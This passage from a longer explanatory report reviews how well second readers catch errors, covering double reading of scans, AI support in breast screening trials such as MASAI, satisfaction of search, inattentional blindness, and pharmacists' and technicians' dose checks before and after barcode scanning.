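| 1,081 emergency head CTs | Brain imaging specialist | 0.4% |
| 1,000 brain and spine scans, first read by a specialist | Another specialist at the same institution | 2% |
| 11,222 randomly chosen CT, MRI and ultrasound examinations | Group of colleagues | 2.7% |
| 506 brain and spine scans | Brain imaging specialist | 13% |
| 1,071 abdominal CTs chosen by the first reader | Colleague | 14% |
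| 773 children's examinations referred to a children's hospital | Children's radiologist | 22% |

Much of the spread in disagreement rates comes from how the cases were chosen. In the abdominal CT study, the first radiologist decided which scans needed a second reading, and presumably chose the difficult ones. Patients referred to a specialist hospital also tend to have complicated diseases. Random samples of a department's work contain many easy or normal examinations, which leave less room for disagreement.

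Specialists usually change more reports than generalists do. In a study of 1,303 body CTs taken after hours, radiologists who worked mainly in abdominal imaging found major discrepancies in 4.4% of the scans they checked, compared with 2.0% for colleagues who did abdominal imaging only part of the time. But judging by the emergency head CTs, specialist knowledge adds little when the first reader rarely makes mistakes.

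Seeing the first report also affects the second reading. Geijer and Geijer cite an earlier review of CT studies in which the rate of major discrepancies was 2.4% overall and lower when the second reader knew what the first had written. Radiologists who read a colleague's report first are more likely to adopt its conclusion, even if it is wrong, although nobody knows how often this happens.

Studies differ in what they count. When a second radiologist checked 512 abdominal CTs of injured patients, 30% of the readings differed in some way, but only 2.3% of patients received different care as a result.

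### Why a discrepancy is not yet a miss

When two radiologists disagree, the second may be wrong. In many of these studies, the first reading was judged against the second, so every disagreement counted against the first reader. Where a final diagnosis was available, the second reading was more accurate in 84% of cases in one study of brain and spine scans, and in 90% in the study at the children's hospital. Those second readers were specialists, and the second reader would be right less often if both radiologists were equally skilled.

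Radiologists also disagree with their own earlier readings. At Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists unknowingly re-read 30 abdominal CTs they had interpreted before and 30 that colleagues had interpreted. Their new readings differed substantially from their colleagues' reports in 26% of cases and from their own in 32%. Brady prefers to call many such cases "discrepancies" rather than "errors" because competent radiologists can reasonably hold different opinions about the same image.

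The number of disagreements can also be lower than the number of errors, since two readers who miss the same tumour agree.

### When the right answer is known

Other studies had an independent way of establishing which patients were ill, such as examining the bowel with a camera after an X-ray. They show how many more abnormalities a second reader finds. The table compares three of the results in Geijer and Geijer's review with the detection rate that two readers would achieve if their misses were independent:

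| Examination | Detection, one reader | Detection, two readers | Detection if misses were independent | False alarms, one reader | False alarms, two readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray for lung cancer | 33% | 46% | 55% | 8% | 13% |
| Barium X-ray of the bowel | 68% | 82% | 90% | 4% | 9% |
| MRI of the breast | 80% | 91% | 96% | 12% | 19% |

In each case, the second reader found a useful number of extra abnormalities, though fewer than if the two readers' errors were independent, and raised more false alarms. As a result, d′, which measures how well readers tell ill patients from healthy ones, hardly improved. It stayed at about 1.0 for lung cancer and rose from 2.2 to 2.3 for the bowel and from 2.0 to 2.2 for the breast. If a patient counts as ill whenever either reader says so, adding a reader has much the same effect as making one reader more willing to report an abnormality.

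Reading together doesn't solve this problem. Pairs of radiologists who discussed the chest X-rays and agreed on an answer found 37% of the lung cancers, while pairs who read separately found 46%. The pairs who discussed the X-rays raised no more false alarms than one reader. In a study of 994 bowel examinations, pairs who read together found no more abnormalities than a single radiologist and raised more false alarms.

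A third reader can reduce both kinds of error. Hessel and colleagues had eight radiologists read 100 chest X-rays independently, then tried various ways of combining their answers. The best method reduced errors by 37%. It let a third radiologist cast the deciding vote when two disagreed, without knowing what they disagreed about.

In Norwegian hospitals where a second radiologist read a third of all examinations, double reading took an estimated 20% to 25% of radiologists' working hours. Geijer and Geijer therefore recommend it only for selected high-risk examinations, and suggest that hospitals might gain more by having specialists do the first reading.

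### Two readers in breast screening

Breast screening programmes normally have two people read every mammogram in Europe, but only one in the United States. If the two readers disagree about whether to recall a woman for more tests, a third reader, the arbiter, often decides. Some programmes hold a consensus conference instead. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* reports that arbitration reduces recalls and causes very few cancers to be missed.

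*Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* measured what the second reader added in 99,013 Dutch screening examinations. Neither reader knew the other's decision.

| | First reader | Added by second reader | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| Recalls without cancer | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |

For every 1,000 women, the first reader found 6.2 cancers and made about 23 unnecessary recalls. The second reader added 0.8 cancers and about 5 unnecessary recalls. (The abstract gives the first reader's unnecessary recalls as 24.4 per 1,000, but its counts work out at 23.4.) About one in five of the first reader's recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with one in seven or eight of those the second reader added.

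These readings were independent double-checks, but many second readers can see the first reader's decision. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* covers 1.1 million women at 43 English screening centres, and the second reader could see the first decision for about two-thirds of them. Second readers who don't know the first decision recall more women and find more cancers. European guidelines nevertheless make no recommendation on whether to hide it, and some British software lets second readers choose whether to look it up.

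Both readers might be tired when they reach the same mammograms at the end of a batch, so a large English randomized trial tested whether having the second reader go through the batch in a different order helped. According to NIHR Evidence's *Accuracy of staff who read mammograms doesn't decline over time*, readers did not get worse over a batch of around 40 mammograms. They recalled fewer women towards the end but found just as many cancers.

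### Cancers that surface between screenings

The Dutch figures do not show how many cancers both readers missed. Pólya's formula for two proofreaders gives a very low estimate of about 13. This assumes that the second reader alone would also have found 616 cancers, in which case both readers found 534 of the same ones and the estimated total is 616 × 616 / 534, or about 711.

That is almost certainly far too few. Screening programmes also track interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening is due. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that, when these count as misses, German double reading found only 70% to 72% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. At 71%, the two Dutch readers would have missed about 285 cancers. Two readers tend to miss the same faint cancers, and neither can see a cancer that doesn't show on the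 image.

Many interval cancers show no visible sign on earlier mammograms. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They saw signs of cancer in 31% of the cases and nothing in the other 69%. *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* describes a similar review of 46 cancers, in which radiologists classed 17% as clear misses, 42% as showing only minimal signs and 41% as invisible. These reviewers knew that the women had cancer, so they may have seen more than the original readers reasonably could have.

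If 31% of the German interval cancers had also been visible, the readers would have found about 89% of the visible cancers (71 out of 71 + 0.31 × 29). Only the visible cancers can be used to judge how well radiologists check, but women want to know how many cancers screening misses for any reason, so the 71% figure is more useful to them. Both figures leave out cancers that the readers missed and that were found only at the next screening or later.

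### AI support in the Swedish trial

For decades, radiologists have used computers to mark suspicious spots on images. In a small study of lung CTs in Geijer and Geijer's review, one radiologist found 50% of the nodules, two found 63%, and one with computer help found 76% to 85%. But in a study of 1.6 million US mammograms from everyday screening between 1998 and 2006, computer-aided detection increased false alarms without a significant rise in the number of cancers found.

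The Swedish MASAI trial tested newer software by randomly assigning 105,915 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The software gave each examination in the AI group a risk score. One radiologist read examinations with a low or intermediate score, and two read those with a high score. The software also gave radiologists detection support, so its results primed their readings.

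*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Recalls hardly changed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists recalled 2.2% of women with AI and 2.0% without it.

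The final results appeared in January 2026. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared the cancers that surfaced after a clear screening:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Detection rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The top of that interval is just below the 20% increase that Gommers and colleagues had decided in advance to accept. The trial therefore gives good evidence that radiologists can do much less reading without missing many more cancers, but it does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 compared with 89) and fewer large ones, but these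 differences could also be due to chance.

The difference in detection rates was statistically significant and came mostly from finding more cancers at screening. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed 7.95 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.76 in the standard group, at screening or in the interval afterwards. Unless chance explains the gap, the radiologists missed about 1.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the standard group that had not yet been diagnosed. Counting these as misses would lower the detection rate of standard double reading from 74% to about 63% (5.0 / 7.95).

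Some of the extra cancers might never have made the women ill. The European panel thinks this is unlikely to explain the increase, because most of them were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The trial also can't separate the effect of using the software to choose which examinations get a second reader from the effect of using it to help radiologists find cancers. Other researchers have kept the AI independent of the radiologists. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's results. Examinations with a high AI score went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them, and this arrangement worked better than standard double reading.

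The AI can give a mammogram a high score without having found the cancer. In the review of 46 interval cancers, it marked the right place in 16 cases and the wrong place in 11. A radiologist who checked only the marked spot in those 11 cases might have passed the mammogram as clear.

An even larger trial, EDITH, began in England in November 2026. CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that the trial will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years. At least one radiologist will still read every mammogram, according to Zhang's report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (2026).

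### AI as a second reader of chest X-rays

Hospitals can also use AI to check a radiologist's report after it is signed. Topff and colleagues tested software that compares the abnormalities it finds on a chest X-ray with those in the report. They ran it on 25,104 X-rays from two Dutch hospitals, and it flagged 5,289 of them (21%) as possible misses.

A radiologist who worked for the software company reviewed the flagged X-rays and judged that 47 contained a missed finding that mattered to the patient. Radiologists at the two hospitals confirmed 35 of these. They rejected seven because the abnormality was not clearly there, three because it was already known and had not changed, and two because it was not important. So fewer than one in 100 of the AI's warnings identified a confirmed miss. Some warnings arose because the radiologist's original report used a general phrase, such as "known extensive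 disease", instead of listing every finding.

The confirmed misses were 0.14% of all the X-rays, far below the usual 3% to 5%. Twenty-five of them were lung nodules, 13 of which were at least a centimetre across. At the general hospital, radiologists had reported nodules on 552 X-rays, and the check found 15 nodules they had missed. If there were no others, the radiologists would have found 97%.

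But there were probably other misses, so 0.14% is better understood as a minimum. Nobody re-read the 19,815 X-rays that the AI did not flag, so anything that both the radiologist and the AI missed remained hidden. The software also looked for only seven kinds of abnormality. The company's radiologist spent about three seconds on average on each flagged X-ray, without access to the patient's earlier images, and relevant misses were rare enough among these X-rays for the low-prevalence effect to apply.

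Despite the large number of false alarms, the company's radiologist needed less than five hours to review all 5,289 flagged X-rays, or under nine minutes per confirmed miss. A second radiologist would have needed more than 400 hours to re-read the whole set, even at one minute per X-ray.

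## Radiologists who stop searching early or miss the unexpected

Radiologists miss some abnormalities that are easy to see for anyone looking for them. After finding one abnormality, a radiologist may miss another that they were also looking for, which researchers call satisfaction of search. A radiologist may also miss something plainly visible that they are not looking for, because their attention is on another task. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, and it can happen whether or not the radiologist has already found something else.

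### Nodules added to chest X-rays

Radiologists described satisfaction of search in the 1960s, but *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1990) was the first laboratory test of it. X-rays with two abnormalities usually differ from X-rays with one in many other ways, so the researchers used the same X-rays with and without an artificial nodule, a small round spot like those that can be tumours. The nodule never overlapped the real abnormality, which looked identical in both versions. The researchers analysed only the readers' reports about the real abnormalities.

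They measured accuracy by the area under a curve that shows how the hit rate rises with the false-alarm rate as a reader's criterion loosens. This area measures sensitivity, as d′ does, and it was significantly smaller when the X-rays contained a nodule.

A reanalysis of this experiment and one from 2000 shows the size of the effect. In *Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, Berbaum and Krupinski write that readers reported 52% of the real abnormalities when the X-ray had no nodule and 45% when it had one.

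Ashman and colleagues found a much larger drop in X-rays of bones with several abnormalities. Readers found the first abnormality about 78% of the time, but the second and third only about 40% of the time. But as Adamo, Gereke and colleagues (2021) note in their review *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"*, the study did not compare identical images. People usually find the easiest abnormality first. If readers find 80% of obvious fractures and 40% of faint ones, they will find the second fracture less often even if finding the first has no effect.

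### From lower accuracy to reluctance

Berbaum and Krupinski's team repeated the experiment with digital X-rays. Twenty radiologists read 64 chest X-rays twice, once with an added nodule and once without. Half of the X-rays showed real abnormalities, such as broken ribs, pneumonia or a collapsed lung. The added nodules no longer affected accuracy, but they made radiologists more reluctant to report anything else. *The Impact of Fatigue on Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography*, by Krupinski, Berbaum and Schartz, found the same reluctance in tired readers.

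| Experiment | Real abnormalities reported, no nodule | With nodule | False alarms, no nodule | With nodule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 and 2000 | 52% | 45% | 19% | 15% |
| 2015 | 35% | 29% | 12% | 8% |
| Tired readers | 39% | 33% | 10% | 5% |

(Each figure lies midway between the rate for the readers' most confident reports and the rate for all their reports.)

Nodules lowered readers' detection rate by 6 or 7 percentage points in every row, so the number of extra misses has hardly shrunk. In the two later experiments, false alarms also fell. The rates correspond to a rise in c from about 0.8 to 1.0, with no fall in d′.

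The reanalysis showed for the first time that the early readers had also become more reluctant to report abnormalities, but they had lost some sensitivity too. When only their most confident reports are counted, hits fell from 44% to 39% while false alarms stayed at 4% to 5%. Berbaum and Krupinski do not know why the effect changed, but they suggest that changes in radiologists' training and practice may be responsible.

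### Whether radiologists stop too soon

The original explanation was that radiologists stop searching once they find something because they feel they have made sense of the image. *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search* (Berbaum, Franken and colleagues, 1991) tested this by timing ten readers. The readers typically inspected an X-ray for 46 seconds, finding the simulated nodule after 18 seconds and the real abnormality after 25. They spent just as long on X-rays with two abnormalities as on those with one or none, so they evidently kept searching after finding the first.

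However, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Satisfaction of search* that the total time can be misleading because it includes the time readers spend examining and reporting the first abnormality. They cite a 2013 study of chest CTs, which readers view by scrolling through many slices. The readers, most of whom were still in training, spent 9 seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and 12 seconds less on the rest.

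Hollingworth and colleagues then ran an experiment that measured search time separately. They asked 60 volunteers and 18 radiologists to find semi-transparent faces in photographs of forests. A photograph could contain an obvious face, a faint one, both or neither. Volunteers found 58% of the faint faces that appeared alone and 48% of those that appeared with an obvious face. Radiologists found 69% and 50%.

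People also gave up sooner after finding an obvious face. When volunteers missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face in the photograph, but 12.8 seconds if they had found an obvious one there too. Radiologists searched for about 32 seconds in the first case and 21 in the second, even though the 21 seconds include the few they needed to report the obvious face.

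The size of the effect depends on how researchers calculate it. In photographs where volunteers found the obvious face first or found only that one, they found 46% of the faint faces, an apparent drop of 12 points from 58%. But this calculation leaves out the photographs where they found the faint face first, which removes successes and no failures. If finding one face had no effect on finding the other, volunteers would find 58 of every 100 faint faces and miss 42. When volunteers found both faces, they found the obvious one first about 88% of the time, so they would find 51 of those 58 faint faces second. The expected rate is therefore 51 / (51 + 42), or 55%, and the real drop is 9 points. Adamo and colleagues warn that many earlier laboratory studies exaggerated the effect in this way.

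Stopping early was also partly reasonable in this experiment, because only a third of the photographs with an obvious face also contained a faint one, compared with half of those without an obvious face. The odds may be different for patients, since someone with one broken bone is probably more likely than average to have another. Volunteers who kept searching longer after a first find showed a smaller effect, but search time accounted for only about a tenth of the differences between volunteers.

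### Abnormalities that radiologists look at and still miss

Radiologists can miss abnormalities they have looked at, and stopping the search early cannot explain those misses. In a 1995 eye-tracking study by Samuel and colleagues, readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. Berbaum reported in *Role of faulty visual search in the satisfaction of search effect* (1998) that readers looked at missed abnormalities for 7.8 seconds when a nodule was present and 7.5 seconds when it was not. The nodule therefore did not cause these misses by leaving readers less time to look at the abnormalities.

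Radiologists who missed an abnormality might have noticed it and dismissed it, or never recognized it as one. To find out which, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues had 20 readers describe aloud what they were looking at in 58 chest X-rays (*Role of faulty decision making in the satisfaction of search effect*). According to Adamo and colleagues, failure to recognize the abnormality was the more common cause.

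One possible reason is that the first finding uses up attention or memory. In laboratory searches, volunteers found more second targets when the first one disappeared after they found it. They were also more likely to miss a second target if their eyes reached it within about half a second of the first.

Another possibility is that the first finding gives radiologists a theory of what is wrong with the patient, so they look for more of the same. People who screened simulated baggage missed fewer second targets when these resembled the first, as a gun and bullets do. But they still missed some when the two were identical, so this can't be the whole explanation.

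Studies of broken bones do not fully fit any of these explanations. Berbaum, El-Khoury and colleagues, in *Missed fractures resulting from satisfaction of search effect*, gave radiologists sets of X-rays from the same patient. The radiologists were less accurate at detecting a subtle fracture on one X-ray if they had reported a fracture on another, although both were the same kind of injury. A similar experiment did not find this effect when the first X-rays showed injuries that needed immediate treatment, which should have drawn the most attention.

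The causes therefore probably vary with the task. Early stopping seems to matter most when people are short of time and the targets are well hidden, as in the forest photographs. In chest X-rays, failing to recognize an abnormality seems to be the larger problem.

### Checklists, computer prompts and a second pass

A written checklist did not reduce satisfaction of search in a 2006 experiment, although it would be expected to help if radiologists stop too soon or search haphazardly. AuntMinnie's *A checklist* describes the experiment, in which 20 radiologists read 57 chest X-rays with the list. It began with the overall impression, then covered the lungs and the other parts of the image.

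Radiologists had to look away from the X-ray to use that list, so Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues tried a spoken version in *The Influence of a Vocalized Checklist on Detection of Multiple Abnormalities*. The spoken list did not make readers less reluctant to report a further abnormality either, although it helped them, and students in particular, to organize their search. The review *Why we still miss breast cancers* still recommends checklists, along with second readers, as a remedy for inattention.

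Computer prompts also failed to reduce satisfaction of search. Berbaum and Caldwell, in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested prompts that always pointed to the nodule and never raised a false alarm. The effect was about as large as in earlier experiments, and readers may have become even more reluctant to report other abnormalities. They may also have searched less for anything the computer had not marked.

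Having readers describe aloud what they were looking at did reduce the effect in one experiment. It may have made them search more deliberately than a checklist does, but nobody seems to have tested it as a remedy in everyday work.

Searching a second time has helped in the laboratory. Cain and colleagues ended a search as soon as volunteers found the first target, then showed them the same display a little later with that target removed. The volunteers found the remaining target as often as if it had been alone from the start. Adamo and colleagues suggest that researchers test a similar method for radiologists, who would hide each abnormality once they had marked it and then search the image again.

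### A gorilla in a lung scan

In 1999, Simons and Chabris asked people to watch a video of a ball game and count the passes. About half didn't notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the game. Drew, Võ and Wolfe adapted the experiment in 2013. They asked 24 radiologists to look for lung nodules in five chest CTs, and inserted a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, into the last one.

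Twenty of the radiologists (83%) did not notice the gorilla, though eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked straight at it. None of the 25 people in a control group without medical training noticed it. The radiologists may have done slightly better, but Hults, Ding and colleagues consider the numbers too small to tell whether expertise helped (*Inattentional blindness in medicine*, 2024).

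Later gorilla experiments had similar results. When 51 chiropractic students viewed 20 X-rays, three of which contained a gorilla, between 10% and 20% noticed each gorilla. In an online survey, only 34 of 699 anaesthetists and trainees (5%) mentioned a gorilla's head inside the shadow of the heart on a chest X-ray. That figure probably understates how many saw it, because the survey asked only whether they had any comments on the case.

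### Unexpected findings that matter to the patient

Radiologists never need to look for gorillas, so those who overlook one might still notice unexpected signs of disease. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The invisible breast cancer*, using a real patient's scan. They asked 50 radiologists, half of them in training, to mark lung nodules in a series of chest CTs. The last scan also showed swollen lymph nodes and a breast tumour 9.1 cm across, about 30 times the size of the smallest nodules.

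Afterwards, 33 of the radiologists (66%) said the scan showed no signs of breast cancer, and 15 (30%) said it showed no swollen lymph nodes. The question about breast cancer was direct, so anyone who had seen the tumour but not thought it part of the task could still report it. A few may have said yes only because they were asked, since two of the 17 who reported breast cancer had just said they had noticed no other medically relevant findings.

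Experience made no difference to whether radiologists reported the tumour. Those who missed it had left medical school an average of 12.1 years earlier, and those who reported it 12.8 years. Chest specialists did no better than the others. The tumour's position may have mattered more. It lay outside the chest wall, while the lymph nodes were inside it, closer to where the radiologists were looking for nodules.

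To check that the abnormalities were visible, Williams and colleagues showed the same scan and a normal one to 30 other radiologists online. This time, the radiologists had to tick which abnormalities were present from a list that included a breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Only one (3%) missed the mass and three (10%) missed the lymph nodes. Nobody reported either in the normal scan.

The scan also contained 11 lung nodules, so satisfaction of search could have contributed to the misses. But the nodules alone cannot explain the misses, because the radiologists with the list saw the same nodules and hardly missed anything. The radiologists who missed the tumour also did not spend significantly less time searching than those who found it.

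Hults and colleagues are reluctant to call this inattentional blindness in the strict sense, which requires that people have no reason to expect what they miss. *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception* explains that radiologists know they should usually report important findings unrelated to the purpose of a scan. They may therefore have kept some attention free for such findings. The distinction makes no difference to the patient, and any attention they did keep free was not enough to reveal a very large tumour.

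The experiment shows that radiologists can overlook medically relevant findings, not only irrelevant ones, but the 66% comes from a single scan and is not a general miss rate. The radiologists were also in a laboratory, where no patient depended on them, and had just read several scans looking only for nodules.

### What radiologists are told to look for

A study of routine work also suggests that instructions matter. Hults and colleagues studied MRI scans of 60 patients known to have a certain kind of lesion. Neuroradiologists who read the scans in the usual way missed the lesions in 21 patients (35%). Two radiologists who were told to look for that kind of lesion missed them in only 4.5 patients on average (8%). The instructions may also have made these two more willing to report a doubtful spot, so some of the improvement could have come with more false alarms.

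Radiologists with a narrow purpose don't always miss more outside it. In another experiment, radiologists read abdominal CTs after learning that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney. They searched the organ being donated more thoroughly but found about the same share of abnormalities in both organs, and 44% overall. Unlike the radiologists who marked lung nodules, they had instructions to report anything that concerned them, which may have kept their attention broader.

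A demanding task also seems to make people more likely to miss the unexpected. Hughes-Hallett and colleagues showed surgeons a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture. Of those who had to count the movements of two instruments, 8% noticed the swab, compared with 47% of those who simply watched.

Tools that help people with their main task can also make them more likely to miss other things. Dixon and colleagues had surgeons and trainees steer a camera to a target inside a cadaver's head that contained a stray screw and an out-of-place optic nerve. An overlay outlining the anatomy helped them steer more accurately, but only one of the 15 who used it noticed either problem, compared with 12 of the 17 without it.

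A list of abnormalities worked in the breast tumour experiment, while the chest X-ray checklists failed. This may be because the checklists showed radiologists where to look, but the list showed them what to look for and required an answer. Such a list helps only with things its author thought of. For the rest, Hults and colleagues suggest a further review by someone with a different task or different expectations, who may be looking for what the first reader ignored.

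## Pharmacists checking prescriptions and filled doses

A pharmacist checking a filled dose can compare it with the doctor's order. If the order is for 25 mg of the heart drug metoprolol and the packet holds 50 mg, anyone who looks at both can see the mistake. Pharmacists also check whether the order itself is safe. That takes judgement, because a dose can match the order and still be too high for the patient or interact dangerously with another drug.

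Three studies suggest that pharmacists find most mismatches but far fewer unsafe orders:

| Study | Check | Errors | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| US teaching hospital, 1999 | Filled doses, by pharmacists | Planted | 88% |
| Same hospital | Filled doses, by nurses | Planted | 82% |
| US teaching hospital, 2006 | Filled doses, by pharmacists | Natural | 79% |
| 57 Dutch hospital pharmacies, 2013 | Doctors' orders, by pharmacists and technicians | Planted | 59% |

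The studies also differ in other ways, so the need for judgement may not explain the whole drop to 59%.

### Errors in filled doses

In a 1999 experiment, Facchinetti, Campbell and Jones put 812 errors into a hospital's unit doses, which are packaged individually. Pharmacists missed 100 of the errors and nurses missed 145, according to *Incidence, type and causes of dispensing errors*, James, Barlow and colleagues' 2009 review of 60 papers.

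Other tests with planted errors produced higher rates. Pharmacy Times (2003) reports that independent double-checks found 93% to 97% of errors in simulated orders and medication carts. A 1998 study listed in ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly* gives a rate of 95%, which would cut the share of wrong prescriptions from 5% to 0.25%.

Cina and colleagues studied natural errors instead. Over seven months, they observed 140,755 doses that technicians had filled and pharmacists checked. A research pharmacist inspected the doses again after the hospital's pharmacists had approved them. Physicians judged which of the remaining errors could have harmed a patient.

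| | Doses | Share of all doses |
|---|---|---|
| Filled by technicians | 140,755 | 100% |
| Wrong before the pharmacist's check | 5,075 | 3.6% |
| Wrong after the check | 1,059 | 0.75% |
| Wrong and potentially harmful | about 249 | 0.18% |
| Potential harm serious | about 70 | 0.05% |
| Potential harm life-threatening | about 2 | 0.001% |

(The review by James and colleagues gives the right counts but swaps two percentages, so that pharmacists seem to have missed 2.9% and caught 0.75%.)

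Poon, Cina and colleagues (2006), in *Medication Dispensing Errors and Potential Adverse Drug Events*, put the hospital's output at about 5.9 million doses a year. At the rates above, about 44,000 of these would leave the pharmacy with an error, and more than 10,000 of them, or about 29 a day, could harm a patient. Nurses intercept about a third of dispensing errors before giving the drug. If that also holds for the potentially harmful ones, about 19 a day would reach patients.

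Most of the errors pharmacists caught were minor, with wrong quantities making up 62% of the total, wrong drugs 11% and wrong strengths 10%. Pharmacists were not especially good at catching dangerous errors. They caught 451 wrong drugs and missed at least 90 (36% of the 249 potentially harmful errors), so they caught at most 83% of wrong drugs and, by the same calculation, at most 83% of wrong strengths.

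The overall figure of 79% is probably also a little too high, because the research pharmacist must have missed some errors. If the research pharmacist found only 79% of the errors that the hospital's pharmacists missed, they missed about 1,340 and caught 75% of the total.

Several factors likely explain why pharmacists did better in the tests with planted errors. People in a test expect errors, while in Cina's hospital only one dose in 28 was wrong. Planted errors may also be easier to spot. Pharmacists at work have other demands on their attention, too. Studies reviewed by James and colleagues link heavy workloads, interruptions and poor lighting to more dispensing errors, though those errors could arise in filling the doses as well as in checking them.

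Pharmacies' own reports are a poor substitute for observation because they probably omit many errors that leave the pharmacy. In two British studies, community pharmacies reported 247 and 280 errors that they had caught, and 39 and 50 that had left the pharmacy, which would give detection rates of 86% and 85%. The reported errors that had left the pharmacy affected less than 0.1% of items, whereas Franklin and O'Grady found errors in 3.3% of the dispensed items they inspected at 11 English pharmacies. They defined errors differently and their procedure was inconsistent, but that is unlikely to explain why their rate was at least 40 times higher.

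### Errors in the orders themselves

For the 2013 study, Dutch researchers invented three patients and sent their medication records to hospital pharmacies in three rounds. The nine records contained 40 errors, including wrong doses, drugs unsuitable for the patient, drug interactions and duplicate orders. A panel of hospital pharmacists had chosen errors that were relevant and unmistakable. The researchers told staff at the 57 pharmacies to treat the invented patients as real and to report the errors they found.

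They detected 59% of the errors and handled 57% correctly, so they nearly always dealt properly with an error once they had noticed it. The detection rate in everyday work may be lower, because these staff knew about the test and each record contained four or five clear errors.

All but one of the hospitals used a computer system to help check orders, so the 59% is essentially a rate for people and software together. With only one hospital for comparison, the study could not show how much the software helped.

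The odds of handling an error correctly were 30% higher where technicians followed protocols, and twice as high where staff checked children's doses by hand. An error that otherwise had a 57% chance of being handled correctly would have a chance of about 63% with the protocols and 73% with the hand checks. But hospitals that take these precautions may also be more careful in other ways.

### Why accuracy above 99% is not a detection rate

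Some hospitals let trained technicians check doses that other technicians have filled, which leaves pharmacists more time for other work. Researchers have tested whether this is safe by comparing the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists. Ambrose, Saya and colleagues (2002), in *Evaluating the accuracy of technicians and pharmacists in checking unit dose medication*, report accuracy rates of 99.52% for pharmacists and 99.89% for technicians at two hospitals in Los Angeles County.

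These figures are the share of doses that were correct after the check, so they include doses that had no error to catch. In Cina's study, 3.6% of doses had errors and the pharmacists caught 79% of those errors, so 99.2% of doses were correct after the check (1 − 0.036 × 0.21). If the pharmacists had approved every dose without looking, 96.4% would still have been correct.

Accuracy therefore reveals the detection rate only if the number of wrong doses before the check is known. The two accuracy figures from Los Angeles are compatible with very different detection rates:

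| Doses wrong before the check | Pharmacists' detection rate | Technicians' detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 87% | 97% |
| 1% | 52% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 4% | 78% |

The comparison between the groups has the same weakness. Ambrose and colleagues assessed the pharmacists first and the technicians in a later phase. If the doses were filled more carefully in that phase, the technicians' accuracy would have been higher even if they were no better at checking.

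In *Pharmacy Technician Refill Checking*, Klammer and Ensom (1994) found that 1.0% of refills checked by pharmacists at a Vancouver hospital still had errors, compared with 0.3% of those checked by a technician. They suggest that with so few errors, checking a random sample of refills might be enough. But they counted only the errors left after the check. If the checkers had caught many others, checking only a sample would let most of those through.

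Measured accuracy is even higher when researchers rely on reports from the wards. Paluck, Thompson and Dumontet (1995), in *Pharmacy Technician Unit Dose Certification Program*, calculated accuracy of 99.99% for pharmacists and 99.98% for technicians from 33 errors reported among 208,592 strips of medicine. They acknowledge that nurses probably did not record every error.

The technicians in that program had to pass a test with planted errors, but the pass mark was again an accuracy rate, 99.8%. If the test had 20 errors in 1,200 strips, a technician could miss two and pass, having caught 90% of the errors. With the same 20 errors in 12,000 strips, a technician could miss all of them and still pass.

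Wilson (2002), in *Review of Tech-Check-Tech*, found ten studies of checking by technicians, but only two gave a detection rate. Technicians caught 97% of errors and pharmacists 94%, so trained technicians are probably about as good as pharmacists at comparing doses with orders. These rates don't measure whether technicians could recognize an unsafe order.

### What barcode scanning has changed

A scanner can compare the code on a packet with the order, so nobody has to spot a mismatch. Poon and colleagues measured the effect of scanning at the hospital that Cina's team had studied. They inspected 115,164 doses before the pharmacy introduced barcodes and 253,984 afterwards. The pharmacists' check stayed essentially the same.

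| Errors left per 10,000 doses | Before barcodes | After barcodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, strength or form, or expired drug | 37 | 6 |
| Wrong quantity or warning label | 51 | 51 |
| All errors | 88 | 57 |

Barcode scanning cut the errors it was meant to prevent by about 85% and made no overall difference to the rest. Potentially harmful errors of all kinds fell by 63%. The pharmacy also reorganized its work when it introduced the scanners, which may account for part of the improvement.

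The results depended on how staff used the scanners. Poon and colleagues report that the errors barcodes were meant to prevent fell by 93% to 96% in two of the pharmacy's three new processes. In the third, where staff stocked the shelves by hand and scanned only one dose from each batch, these errors fell by 60%, and the potentially harmful ones became 2.4 times as common. Drugs could get mixed up on the shelf, and staff could approve a whole batch after scanning one correct dose. Some technicians also bypassed the scanner by pasting in the code of a drug that was hard to scan.

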